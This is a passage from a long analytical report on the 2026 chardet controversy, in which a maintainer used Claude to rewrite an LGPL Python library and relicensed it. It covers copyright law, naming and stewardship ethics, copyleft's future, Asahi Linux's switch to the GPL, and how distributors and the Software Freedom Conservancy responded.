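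Kladaric considers it "genuinely unclear" whether version 7 is a derivative work and would leave the question to a judge. The Build, by contrast, states that Pilgrim is right. It compares a model trained on the old code to someone looking into the clean room through a one-way mirror. The comparison is fair and rules out any claim that Claude was a clean implementer, but Blanchard had already conceded that he had no real clean room. Like Pilgrim's, The Build's argument is incomplete because it doesn't identify anything in version 7 that belongs to the earlier authors.

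### Europe

The leading European case is *SAS Institute v. World Programming*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2012. World Programming had written software that could run programs made for SAS's statistical system. It had studied how the system behaved and read the manuals, but there was no suggestion that it had seen the source code. The court held that copyright does not protect a program's functionality, programming language or data file format. This favors Blanchard on compatibility and would cover what Claude learned by running old versions of chardet. The ruling helps him less with the old files that Claude read, because the court added that using another company's source code to create similar elements could amount to copying part of the program.

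Chan-jo Jun, a German lawyer, discussed chardet at FOSS Backstage, an open-source conference in Berlin. According to Blanchard, Jun urged people to look past similar text and ask whether the new program has the same "functionality architecture". Blanchard says Jun also accepted that relicensing could be legal if the architecture was genuinely new, whatever tool produced it. Blanchard is a party to the dispute and may have left out qualifications Jun made. As reported, Jun's approach would lead a German court to much the same comparison as Walker's test.

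### Have courts ruled on AI rewrites?

Perens wrote in March 2026 that courts had so far not sided with plaintiffs claiming that AI work infringed their copyright. The best-known American rulings of 2025 did not really test whether AI output infringes. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge held that training Claude on books was fair use, but the authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta's models could reproduce no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book.

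A German court had already ruled the other way. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts, and the court held that both these answers and the storage of the lyrics in the model infringed copyright. By that reasoning, the chardet class that Claude recited from memory could also count as a copy. But that would not make version 7 a copy, because it doesn't contain the class.

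These cases concern works that a model was trained on or reproduced, whereas Claude wrote a replacement for a program it had been exposed to. According to The Build, no court had ruled on an AI clean room by the spring of 2026, and Blanchard likewise knew of no ruling on AI-assisted reimplementation. The first court to hear such a case may have to decide whether a model's training counts as access by the person who uses it. The answer would matter little for chardet, because Blanchard had read the old code himself.

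## If the rewrite was legal, was it still wrong?

Even if version 7 contains nothing that belongs to Pilgrim or the other earlier authors, and Blanchard could lawfully license it however he liked, many of his critics would still object. Some think he should have given the new program a new name, and others think he betrayed the trust of people who had contributed to a copyleft project. Pilgrim made neither argument.

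### Should version 7 have had a new name?

Kladaric considers the name a worse mistake than the rewrite or the use of AI. Blanchard called version 7 an independent work but released it as the next version of chardet. Kladaric thinks he kept the name because "the value is in the name". Thousands of projects already depended on chardet, and their developers had come to trust it over twelve years.

Kladaric also says Blanchard should have published the new program as "chardetect" under the MIT license and announced that chardet 6 was the last LGPL version and would get only security fixes. Users could then have switched when they were ready. This would not have hurt Blanchard's chances of getting the program into the Python standard library because, as Kladaric points out, the library's developers care about a package's license and quality, not its name on PyPI, the public index from which programmers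 install Python packages.

Jonathan LaCour, a Fellow of the Python Software Foundation, greatly prefers the MIT license to copyleft, but he agrees about the name. In Mission Cloud's *Before You Use AI to Rewrite a GPL Library, Read This*, he says he thinks Blanchard "piggybacked on the existing project" by using its name, repository and PyPI entry, and that a separate project would have been "a big fat nothing-burger". Corbet predicted that a new module called "detectchar", with the same API, would have drawn far less criticism.

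A new name would not have resolved Pilgrim's objection, though. He complained that the maintainers knew the old code, and they would have known it whatever they called the new version, although Kladaric thinks Pilgrim would have had no grounds to object to a separate project. LaCour agrees with Pilgrim that version 7 is a derivative work, and if it is, Blanchard would still have violated the LGPL by publishing the same files under the name chardetect.

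Kladaric's charge of inconsistency is also weaker than it sounds, because programs often keep their names after their code is replaced. Altai, for example, kept the name OSCAR after it rewrote the parts copied from Computer Associates. Blanchard can consistently say that version 7 is new code and also the next release of the product he maintains. Kladaric has a better point about choice, because anyone whose project accepted the latest chardet received a different program under a different license without deciding to.

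Blanchard agrees that a new name would have prevented the controversy, and says he considered one. He kept the old name so that users would get a faster and more accurate detector with their next update. Otherwise he would have had to mark chardet as deprecated, which would have produced warnings across a huge number of installations, and some projects would never have switched. Having maintained chardet for over twelve years, he thought a smooth upgrade was the right choice for users.

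This is a good practical argument, but Blanchard overstates it when he suggests the faster code could measurably reduce energy use. He gives no estimate, and download counts don't show how often anyone runs the detector.

In elvex's *He rewrote chardet with Claude. The internet blew up. Here's his take* (2026), an interview by two former colleagues, Blanchard said the criticism of the name probably had "some merit". He said he didn't care what the program was called and would have renamed it if he could have made the new package install in place of the old one. Python packaging allows something close to that. He could have published the rewrite under its own name, then released a final chardet with only a few lines of code to install the new package and pass calls to it. Users would have got the improvements automatically, although Kladaric wanted them to choose.

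Keeping the chardet name also drew users into the license dispute automatically, and some of them left, so they didn't get the faster detector. *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade* (Feldroy, 2026) describes one such case. Feldroy was eager to try version 7 in binaryornot, a small package that tells text files from binary ones, but saw valid arguments on both sides, didn't want to get involved, and eventually removed chardet altogether.

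### Stewards and owners

The Build objects on the broader principle that a maintainer looks after a project for the next person and doesn't own it. Blanchard controlled the repository and the PyPI entry, so he could publish whatever he liked as chardet, but that control didn't give him the other contributors' consent to new terms. By this principle, a maintainer should not relicense a project even where the law allows it.

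The blog The Build contrasts chardet with pgBackRest, a backup tool for PostgreSQL. David Steele, its maintainer, announced in April 2026 that he was archiving it after losing his funding. PGX, the company behind the blog, then started a fork to support its own clients. It kept the MIT license, and at Steele's request it named the fork pgxbackup and published it at a separate address.

PGX behaved well, but unlike Blanchard, it was an outsider copying a project whose maintainer was reachable and, as it turned out, likely to return. Blanchard had been publishing chardet for over a decade, and its original author had vanished. The Build advises people who can't reach an original author to fork under a different name. By that rule, the volunteers who rescued chardet after 2011 should have renamed it, although Pilgrim thanked them for their work when he came back.

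Meeker explains that a project's name, unlike its code, is usually a matter for trademark law, which concerns the source and quality of a product. She thinks Blanchard may have been as responsible as anyone for chardet as it stood in 2026, so he may effectively control the name. American law supports her view, because it presumes that an owner has abandoned a trademark after three years without using it, and Pilgrim published his last release in 2008. She still thinks keeping the name may have been a strategic mistake, because it could confuse people about which program they were getting.

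Meeker also worries about what lawyers call "dead hand control", in which people who left a project long ago, or their heirs, use old copyrights to restrict those who depend on it now. Blanchard made a similar point in the interview, saying it was weird to call something the property of a person who had deleted it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Pilgrim should still decide how the maintainers run chardet, but it doesn't release them from the LGPL, because deleting a repository doesn't give up the copyright in its contents.

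In his description of chardet 7.7.0, Blanchard credits Pilgrim as the original creator and states that releases from version 7 on are not derived from Pilgrim's code. He also restored Pilgrim's lost commits to the repository, in a separate branch.

### Legal and legitimate

Some critics would have objected even if the rewrite had been released under a different name. In *Is legal the same as legitimate*, Hong accepts most of the legal case for AI rewrites but argues that people can obey the law and still behave badly. Hong's examples are aggressive but lawful tax avoidance and a company that legally acquires the patent on an old drug and raises its price a hundredfold.

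Hong sees the LGPL as a social compact as well as a legal license. People contributed to chardet on the understanding that anyone who built on their work would share the result on the same terms. They felt able to give their work away because they trusted others to do the same. A court might find that version 7 is a new work, but Hong thinks Blanchard would still have broken those contributors' trust.

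In chardet's case, the person accused of breaking the compact had done most of the work under it. But other people helped in ways that git doesn't record. Blanchard said in the elvex interview that when users reported a web page that chardet misread, he added it to the test files. He then required version 7 to score well on those files. So the rewrite benefited from their help even if it contains none of their code. Hong thinks copyright law overlooks this kind of debt.

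Hong also quotes Kooyman, of the Free Software Foundation, who calls it "highly antisocial" to refuse others the rights you received yourself. This criticism doesn't quite fit Blanchard, because anyone who gets version 7 from him may use, study, change and share it, with fewer conditions than before. But his relicensing lets a company improve chardet, ship it in a closed product and deny its own customers those rights, and the criticism fits such a company better.

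Hong overstates how much the old license required. Hong describes the GPL as also applying to companies that offer modified code as a network service, but that condition belongs to the Affero GPL, a stricter license. Under the LGPL, a firm could run an improved chardet on its own servers and share nothing. A firm that shipped its improvements owed the source code only to recipients and didn't have to send anything back to Blanchard. Blanchard made nearly all the commits, which suggests that the license brought the project little help, although more companies might have kept their changes private without it.

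### The comparison with GNU

antirez thinks that many critics of AI rewrites are forgetting their own history. Many of them had cheered when Richard Stallman and his followers rewrote the UNIX tools for the GNU project. antirez believes that rules should apply whether or not we like the results.

Hong replies that the GNU programmers turned proprietary software into free software, whereas Blanchard removed a protection from software that was already free. In the interview, however, Blanchard found it ironic that free-software supporters were angry with him for making a program with fewer restrictions.

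They disagree because two aims of free software conflict in this case: letting the next developer do more with the code, and guaranteeing the same freedom to everyone who receives it later. GNU's tools advanced both, since UNIX's license had offered neither. Version 7 gives developers more freedom but removes the guarantee for later users. So someone who cares about the guarantee can consistently support GNU and object to chardet 7.

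Hong is less fair in accusing antirez of treating the legal answer as settling the matter, because antirez also asks whether copyright is ethical. He argues that the progress of human culture matters more than protecting individual owners. In his view, software has advanced quickly because programmers were free to build on each other's ideas. He adds that people who reimplement a program should contribute something new, as Stallman asked GNU's programmers to do by making their tools faster or more capable than the originals. Version 7 easily meets that standard. But antirez doesn't explain what, if anything, a developer owes to authors who chose copyleft.

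Ronacher (2026), in *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, also mostly leaves that question aside, acknowledging "an obvious moral question" but saying it isn't what interests him. He believes society is better off when people share, and that the GPL works against sharing by restricting what others can do. He had already begun his own replacement for GNU Readline, a library for editing text at the command line, because of its GPL license. He concedes that authors probably don't feel great when AI rewrites their work and their authorship is erased.

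Hong answers that the GPL only requires people who share modified code to do so on equal terms. Hong argues that the benefits of a permissive license go mostly to those with the money and engineers to exploit the code. Hong also observes that antirez and Ronacher are famous programmers who gain from easy rewrites, while less prominent contributors lose the protection they relied on. Their stake in the issue is a reason to read both writers carefully, but it doesn't refute their arguments, and Ronacher had declared his own bias.

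### Leaked Windows code and Next.js

According to Kladaric, the sharpest observation on GitHub came from a commenter who imagined someone running leaked Windows source code through a language model and releasing the output as open source. The commenter argued that anyone who would object to that has to explain why chardet is different. Kladaric thinks the only difference is how much sympathy people have for the copyright holder.

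Microsoft also keeps most of the Windows source secret, so someone who uses a leak may be misusing trade secrets, whereas Pilgrim published chardet and invited people to read it. The hypothetical developer gives the model the whole original program, but Blanchard gave Claude a specification, and Claude read a handful of the old files during the rewrite. A closer parallel would be a rewrite of a proprietary program whose owner had published the source for people to read but not to reuse.

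That version of the example is still a useful test of consistency. antirez would have to accept the rewrite if the new code was truly different, and he says the rules are the same for everyone. Ronacher expects abandoned proprietary programs to reappear just as GPL ones do. The example is harder for people who welcome free copies of proprietary software but think copyright should stop Blanchard. Hong avoids the problem by conceding the legal point and objecting only to the direction of the change, but that would make a free rewrite of Windows easier to defend than chardet 7.

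Something close to the original example has since happened. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Open source maintainers need an answer to AI clean rooms* quotes an account of a developer who had posted the leaked source code of Claude Code. Anthropic was having copies taken down within minutes. Fearing a lawsuit, the developer used OpenAI's coding agent to rewrite about 512,000 lines in another language overnight and called the result a clean-room version. It is hard to believe that anyone carefully checked the new code against the old in that time.

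Both sides also cite Next.js, a framework for building websites that the company Vercel publishes under the MIT license. Cloudflare's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* introduced a replacement called vinext. Ronacher noted that Vercel had happily used AI to reimplement Bash, a GPL-licensed command-line program, but was visibly upset when someone did the same to Next.js. Kladaric concludes that people approve of such rewrites until the code being rewritten is their own. Hong concludes that companies like Vercel want others to share with them but don't want to share in return.

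According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Vercel attacked vinext as insecure and unfit for production, and its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, associated it with sloppy "vibe coding". Those criticisms of the product don't show that Vercel thought Cloudflare had no right to make it. The MIT license already allowed Cloudflare to copy and modify Next.js, so the case also doesn't test whether it is wrong to rewrite code to avoid copyleft.

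Cloudflare's vinext does bear on the argument about names. Cloudflare offered it as a drop-in replacement, as Blanchard did with version 7, but gave it its own name and left Next.js users to decide whether to switch. A quarrel followed, so LaCour's "nothing-burger" seems optimistic. Blanchard said in the interview that an article about an AI rewrite of Next.js had persuaded him he could do the same with chardet.

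### What cheap rewrites do to copyleft

Copyleft has always depended partly on software being expensive to write. A company that disliked the GPL could write its own version of a program, but complying was usually cheaper. Blanchard concedes that AI has changed this and that the change is "genuinely disruptive to copyleft as an enforcement mechanism". He argues that reimplementation was always lawful and is now affordable for individual maintainers as well as large companies. antirez welcomes the change because small groups can now compete with big companies' software.

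Chardet's example doesn't fully support Kladaric's fear that every copyleft project is now "one Claude session away" from a permissive or proprietary license. Blanchard was replacing a fairly small program that he knew better than almost anyone, and he had thousands of test files to check the result. A company rewriting a large, unfamiliar program would have much more to verify, even if an agent wrote the code overnight.

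Perens thinks the damage extends well beyond copyleft. He told The Register, a technology news site, that the economics of software development were "dead, gone, over, kaput". As Blanchard recalls it, Perens described giving a language model the documentation for an expensive program and getting a working clone within a couple of days, for much less than the program cost. Perens didn't need the source code, so a proprietary license would have protected that program no better than the GPL.

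If clones become this cheap, developers will struggle to charge much for simple programs. But Perens's conclusion is too sweeping, because customers also pay for support, reliability and someone to blame. antirez expects automated copies that add nothing new to have only modest value, and thinks developers will compete on design and support.

Meeker doubts that avoiding copyleft through a clean room is usually worthwhile. Maintaining a separate version is almost always more expensive than complying with the license, and other people may not trust the new version enough to use it. Her argument about cost fits a company that rewrites someone else's active project and then has to keep up with it, but it fits chardet poorly, because Blanchard already maintained the original and had no rival version to follow. Maintenance even became easier for him. He published three more releases within about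 three weeks, whereas he had once gone three years without one. Her point about trust fits chardet better, as Feldroy's decision shows.

She agrees that copyleft is dying but blames a long decline rather than AI. Corbet thinks copyleft's future would look "even dimmer" if a rewrite by a language model is enough to remove a copyleft license, but adds that other software licenses would be in danger too. He notes the irony that the end of copyright might be part of what copyleft's supporters wanted.

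Some developers have tried to write new protections. 12 Grams of Carbon proposes a "Ship of Theseus license", an addition to a project's main license. The addition defines equivalent software as a derivative work if someone uses AI to produce it from the project's code, documentation or behavior. Hong suggests extending copyleft to specifications, including a project's API and test suite.

Neither idea is likely to work through copyright alone. A developer can't make something a derivative work by declaring it one, and someone who copies only a program's behavior doesn't need the owner's permission. 12 Grams of Carbon says that its license enforces nothing by itself and is mainly an attempt to make the authors' wishes clear. Stronger legal protection for a program's behavior would also have a serious drawback for free software, because the owners of UNIX could have used it against GNU.

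Open-source programmers may therefore have to rely more on social pressure. Weinberg (2026) suggests that they could learn from makers of open hardware, who have long shared their designs without comprehensive legal protection.

### Asahi Linux moves the other way

In November 2026, the Asahi Linux developers, who make Linux run on Apple's own processors, responded to AI-assisted copying by adopting copyleft. They announced that they were moving all their repositories from the MIT license to version 2 or later of the GPL. They had chosen MIT so that other open-source operating systems, such as the BSD family, could use their work.

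Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes the Asahi developers' announcement. They wrote that people had repeatedly tried to hijack the project and make money from Linux on Apple machines. In some extreme cases, they said, others had taken unfinished code from contributors' personal repositories and published it without credit, or had "lazily rewritten" it with a language model "to obfuscate its origin". They concluded that a permissive license was "no longer viable" for them. The quoted passages include neither the names of those responsible nor the copied code, so outsiders can't judge from them how much AI contributed to the problem.

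They also wrote that the MIT license explicitly allowed this, which is not entirely true. If the copiers removed the copyright notice from substantial parts of the code, they were already violating the license.

The GPL will help Asahi against people who put its new code in a closed product. It should also help against a superficial rewrite meant to disguise copying, which would probably still be a derivative work. But it gives no extra protection against a truly new program. chardet was under a copyleft license for twenty years, and that didn't stop Blanchard from replacing it.

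Hong had predicted that copyleft would become more necessary as rewriting became easier, and Asahi's developers evidently agree. The news site It's FOSS, whose report Slashdot quotes, believes Asahi is the first major open-source project to adopt copyleft specifically because of AI-assisted copying. Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) compares the move to Wine's. Wine, which runs Windows programs on other systems, switched from MIT to the LGPL in 2002 over concerns about proprietary versions.

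The change makes things harder for people who did nothing wrong. OpenBSD, one of the systems Asahi had hoped to help, relies on Asahi's m1n1 bootloader to run on Apple's machines, and BSD developers have criticized the new license. They can keep using the code already published under the MIT license, but future improvements will come with conditions they had not expected.

The Build's principle that maintainers should never change a project's license has an awkward consequence, because it would rule out Asahi's change as well as Blanchard's. Like Blanchard, Asahi's developers kept their project's name and changed the terms on people who had come to depend on it. Hong's principle would allow Asahi's change, because it obliges people who build on shared work to share in return.

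## How did the discussion unfold, and what changed because of it?

Blanchard answered Pilgrim within a day, and neither he nor his critics gave way. On 5 March Corbet saw no sign that anyone would. The argument led Blanchard to change chardet's license again three weeks later, but because of a different legal problem from the one Pilgrim had raised.

### The thread on GitHub

Jason Scott, the archivist who had vouched for Pilgrim's identity, stayed out of the argument that followed, and Pilgrim wrote nothing more in the thread. Others continued the discussion, and after about a week issue 327 had more than 240 comments.

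Kladaric thought most of the responses were unhelpful. Some people compared Blanchard to a sex offender. Others offered to fund lawsuits, called his work a risk to every program that depended on it, or told him to step down. A group called Monadic Sheep volunteered to take over the project, and someone posted a rewrite in the programming language Rust to prove a point.

Mike Hoye defended Blanchard in the thread without defending AI. He argued that open source fails if developers have to maintain essential software alone for years and everyone then attacks them for accepting the only help on offer, "however reprehensible it might be". In that case, he wrote, open source is "just a popularity contest". Kladaric agreed and asked where the critics had been for the previous twelve years.

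That complaint about how people treated Blanchard is fair, but it justifies his use of Claude better than it justifies the new license, since Claude could have written an LGPL version just as quickly. Copyright owners also keep their rights even if they don't help with maintenance.

The story also became less accurate as it spread. In *Python 'Chardet' Package Replaced With LLM-Generated Clone, Re-Licensed*, ewhac told readers of the news site Slashdot that the maintainers had run the existing code and tests through Claude, but Blanchard's log describes a different process.

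Some programmers worried more about quality than about licensing. In a social media discussion that the developer Foxboron started, one participant noted that the rewrite was about 15,000 lines long and had been open for review for only three days, although nearly a million projects depended on chardet by GitHub's count. Another expected security problems. Foxboron replied that outsiders shouldn't fault an understaffed project for how it merges its work, and asked people not to descend on it as a group.

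The worry about review had some basis. According to chardet's changelog, version 7.0 made undocumented changes to the names it reported for some encodings, which could break programs that relied on the old names. Blanchard restored the old names by default on 11 March. A month later he released a fix for a crash that affected about 2% of all possible two-byte inputs. These are ordinary bugs, but they contradict his description of the rewrite as a drop-in replacement.

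### The NVIDIA employee's warning

An NVIDIA employee opened a separate issue warning that the copyright dispute made version 7.0.0 too great a legal risk for its users. The employee stressed that these were personal opinions, called the release "absolutely toxic", and seriously doubted that NVIDIA's lawyers would approve it for any use if they heard about it.

Kladaric concludes that the rewrite made chardet less usable. Companies could live with the LGPL, a known restriction, but he thinks no company with a functioning legal department will accept a disputed license. This goes further than his evidence, because the employee was predicting what lawyers would do, not reporting a decision. Bruce Perens also advised against rejecting such programs over legal risk.

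Still, a company can avoid version 7 without believing Pilgrim. It can stay on version 6.0.0, whose license nobody disputes, and give up the extra speed and accuracy. For many companies, that is cheaper than paying a lawyer to assess version 7's license.

Another option is to use version 7 while following the LGPL. The company would then probably meet the earlier authors' conditions if Pilgrim is right, and would have done only a little unnecessary work if Blanchard is. This doesn't help organizations that refuse LGPL code, such as the Apache Software Foundation, and they were among those with the most to gain from a permissively licensed chardet.

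### Can anyone own code that Claude wrote?

Pilgrim's objection concerned whether version 7 contains other people's work. Readers soon asked whether anyone owns the copyright in the new code at all. If nobody does, nobody can set conditions on its use, so the MIT license's requirement to keep the copyright notice has no force.

The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, that copyright protects only what a human creates. It said that with current systems, prompts alone, even when revised many times, don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors, because a prompt conveys ideas and the system determines how to express them.

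People can still own what they contribute themselves. The Office mentions human work that remains recognizable in the output, creative changes to the output, and creative selection or arrangement of it. It judges each case separately, and courts may disagree.

Suppose Blanchard tells Claude to rule out every encoding in which the bytes are invalid, and Claude writes forty lines of code to do it. By the Copyright Office's reasoning, Blanchard supplied an idea, so nobody owns the forty lines. If he then rewrites ten of them by hand, he owns his changes if they are creative enough for copyright.

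On this view, version 7 is probably a mixture. The changelog credits the rewrite to Blanchard "via Claude". According to the changelog, he used no AI for the changes listed under his name without that label, including a fix in version 7.1.0 for ordinary text that chardet mistook for UTF-7. Other people contributed a few changes too. Blanchard might also claim copyright in the program's overall arrangement, since he directed the design, although copyright doesn't protect choices that the task or efficiency dictates.

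To show that version 7 was independent of the old code, Blanchard emphasized that its detailed choices came from Claude rather than from his memory. But to own the copyright, he would need to show that enough of those choices were his. Both can be true of different parts of the program, though crediting more of the code to Claude reduces how much of it he can claim to own.

#### What the Supreme Court left undecided

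By coincidence, the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about AI authorship on 2 March 2026, the day Blanchard released version 7.0.0. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register the copyright in a picture that he said his AI system had made on its own, and he named the system as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author.

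Foxboron took the news to mean that the Supreme Court had "already dismissed such cases" and that a precedent was forming. But when the Court declines a case, it sets no precedent and expresses no view on whether the lower court was right. The lower court's ruling stays in force, so Thaler doesn't get his registration. That ruling binds only the lower federal courts in Washington, D.C., though other courts may find it persuasive.

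The appeals court's ruling is also narrower than many people assumed. Thaler had presented the picture as made without a human author, so the judges didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool. They declined to consider his later argument that he was the author because he had built and used the system. Blanchard's case is much less extreme, since he wrote requirements, reviewed the code and had Claude revise it, but the ruling doesn't settle whether that was enough to make him an author.

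Whether anyone can own AI output is a separate question from whether that output can infringe someone else's copyright. A participant in Foxboron's discussion explained the difference by comparing it to converting a song between audio formats. Converting an MP3 to AAC creates nothing new that the person converting it could own, but publishing the AAC file without permission still infringes the copyright in the song. Similarly, even if no one owns Claude's work on version 7, the release could still contain something that belongs to Pilgrim.

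### From MIT to 0BSD

Richard Fontana, who works at Red Hat, was the most influential person to raise the ownership question. He wrote to Fedora's legal mailing list on 19 March that the "possibly questionable thing" was putting the MIT license on code that was apparently almost entirely AI-generated, if copyright does not protect such code. He thought projects like this needed an easy way to indicate which license should cover any creative work people added later.

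Five days later, Blanchard released version 7.3.0 under 0BSD, a license that lets anyone use, copy, change and distribute the software for any purpose without keeping a copyright notice. Fontana described the change as a response to the issue he had raised. Blanchard writes that 0BSD is equivalent to placing the code in the public domain and "sidesteps the question" of whether copyright protects AI-generated code.

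Under 0BSD, users can do the same things whether Blanchard owns the code or nobody does. If he owns it, the license lets them do as they like, and if nobody owns it, they don't need permission. Under the MIT license, they had to keep the notice only if he owned the code.

| If version 7 is … | Under MIT | Under 0BSD |
|---|---|---|
| independent, and Blanchard owns the code | Users must keep the notice | Users have no conditions to meet |
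| independent, and nobody owns the code | Nobody can enforce the notice requirement | Users have no conditions to meet |
| a derivative work of the old chardet | The LGPL applies, and Blanchard could not offer MIT | The LGPL applies, and Blanchard could not offer 0BSD |

The last row describes Pilgrim's objection, which the change to 0BSD does not resolve. Blanchard can't give away rights that belong to the earlier authors, however permissive his license is. Pilgrim had asked for the LGPL, and 0BSD is even further from it than MIT is.

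Doubts about ownership are less of a problem for a permissive project than for a copyleft one. A reader of Corbet's article noted on 5 March that the MIT license is already close to having no copyright, so a maintainer who chose it would hardly care if some of the code were in the public domain. Copyleft needs an owner who can enforce it. If Blanchard had kept the LGPL for version 7, as Pilgrim wanted, and the new code was independent of the old, companies might have been free to ignore the license on the parts Claude wrote.

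Another reader pointed out that anyone could take public-domain code, add their own work under the LGPL and release the combination under that license. Pilgrim's supporters could do this with version 7, though the license would cover only the code they added.

Blanchard also applied the new license retroactively. According to the release notes for 7.3.0, all earlier 7.x releases should be considered 0BSD-licensed too. The changelog now describes 7.0.0 as a "0BSD-licensed rewrite", but the original release note, which Willison quoted in March, described it as MIT-licensed. Owners may offer old code on more generous terms, so this is fine for Blanchard's own work. But the changelog credits Alex Rembish with a fix in 7.0.1, and dropping the notice requirement for any code Rembish owned would have needed Rembish's agreement, which the changelog doesn't mention. Little was at stake, so nobody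 seems to have complained, but the same problem on a larger scale had kept Blanchard from relicensing the old chardet for years.

The legal position is less clear outside the United States. A participant on Fedora's list asked what would happen if courts decided that copyright doesn't protect AI-generated code, since public-domain status in the United States would not help users in the European Union. An explicit license like 0BSD helps because users can rely on it wherever a court decides that Blanchard owns the code.

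### What distributors and other projects did

Linux distributions copy and distribute chardet themselves, so they can't leave the licensing question entirely to its maintainer. Beasley, who packages chardet for Fedora, asked for advice on 5 March. He had contributed two corrections to chardet's LGPL information over the years. He saw no great urgency, since he could keep Fedora on version 6.0.0 "for quite a while", but he expected to face more and more cases like this.

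Fontana answered that Fedora typically doesn't second-guess a project's decision to change its license, with some notable exceptions. On 6 March he added that Red Hat, which sponsors Fedora, faced the same issue in at least one other setting and would probably want a consistent approach. Neither he nor Beasley announced one on the list. Fontana later advised that, in his view, the LGPL doesn't apply. This removed the main legal reason for Fedora to stay on the old version but didn't commit it to upgrading.

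The OpenBSD project took a stricter line on AI-generated code in general. According to a participant on Fedora's list, it thought it should not accept such code for redistribution while the eventual license was uncertain. The 0BSD license resolves that concern only if the code contains nothing from the earlier authors. It is unclear how Debian and most other distributions dealt with version 7.

Requests had dropped chardet in 2021 because of the LGPL. According to Foxboron, in the first days after the release, the Requests developers planned to make chardet 7 or later their only character detection library again because it was now under the MIT license. This would have put version 7 into a vast number of Python installations. It is not clear whether they went through with the plan once the dispute grew.

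Feldroy, by contrast, had removed chardet from binaryornot by 10 March, after also trying an alternative. Cookiecutter, a popular tool for creating projects from templates, depends on binaryornot. One project dropping chardet doesn't show that users left in large numbers, and total download figures can't show it either, because they don't separate version 7 from older versions.

### The Conservancy's analysis

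Like Fontana, the licensing expert Bradley Kuhn commented after the switch to 0BSD. Kuhn is a policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free-software projects and enforces copyleft licenses. Posting as bkuhn, he said he was leading the Conservancy's analysis of the chardet case. He said the Conservancy would publish the results, but that the work would take a long time, "for good reason". In the meantime, he advised anyone using chardet commercially to call their lawyer.

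Kuhn was more cautious than Fontana but didn't contradict him, because Kuhn proposed to study the case before giving an answer. His advice to companies, which came from an organization committed to copyleft, is therefore a warning about uncertainty, not a finding that Blanchard broke the license.

Software Freedom Conservancy's *LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations* (2026) announced general advice on 18 June, after months of consultation with developers. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026) explains that the committee behind the advice first met in November 2025, over three months before the chardet rewrite, so the advice was not simply a reaction to it.

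Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* doesn't name chardet, but several of its points are relevant to the dispute. It urges people not to jump to conclusions about whether AI tools are "copyright-washing-machines that ruin copyleft". It says the legal effect of training AI on copyleft code is undecided, but that if a developer points an AI system at a copyleft project and asks for a patch, the patch must carry that project's license.

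Blanchard's rewrite falls between these two cases. He didn't ask Claude to patch the old program, but Claude did read some of its files. The advice doesn't specify how much of a project a model may read before a separate program must use that project's license, which is the question in the chardet case that most needs an answer.

Blanchard was more open about his use of AI than many developers would be. The Conservancy asks people to disclose which AI system they used and to keep detailed records of their sessions. Blanchard labeled his AI-assisted changes and published his full transcripts, including the parts that hurt his case.

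The Conservancy also recommends copyleft as the safest choice for AI-assisted work, partly because the widely used models were trained on so much copyleft code. If a model reproduced some of chardet's old code, a compatible copyleft license would avoid a conflict with the LGPL. But if nobody owns purely AI-generated code, neither a copyleft license nor the MIT license would be enforceable on it.

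The Conservancy promised to publish more about the legal questions during 2026 and 2027. It does not appear to have published its analysis of chardet by early December 2026.

### Chardet in late 2026

Blanchard has continued to develop version 7 without returning to the LGPL or renaming the program. The latest release, 7.7.0, came out on 18 October under 0BSD. He reports that it correctly identifies 99.7% of 3,138 test files and, when compiled, runs 359 times as fast as version 6.0.0. His changelog includes plans for a version 8.

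In version 7.4.0, on 26 March, Blanchard removed an overlap between the training and test data, according to chardet's release notes. This partly supports Ahmed Tahri's complaint that the project trained its models on test files, since some earlier accuracy figures were based partly on texts used in training. The notes don't identify Tahri's project as the source of those texts. Accuracy rose from 98.6% to 99.3% in the same release, after other improvements, so the overlap probably didn't explain most of the program's success.

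There is no sign of a new attempt to get chardet into the Python standard library. Blanchard would have to offer the code under a license that the Python Software Foundation accepts, which Meeker thinks would probably be Apache 2.0. The foundation would then have to consider whether Blanchard can license what Claude wrote, a question that using 0BSD avoids. It would also have to consider whether Pilgrim is right that Blanchard can't license any of the code without the earlier authors' consent.

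The practical objections from 2014 and 2015 have also become stronger. Blanchard published at least thirteen releases between March and October, many with fixes that users would want quickly, but Python adds features to its standard library only once a year.

None of the later accounts of the dispute mentions a lawsuit or a second public statement from Pilgrim. His silence doesn't forfeit his claim, because American law generally gives a copyright owner three years to sue over each infringement, and a new release that infringed would start a new three-year period. But American authors have to register a work before they can sue over it, and those who register only after the infringement began usually can't recover their legal fees. A lawsuit would be an expensive way to pursue Pilgrim's only request, that the maintainers restore the old license.
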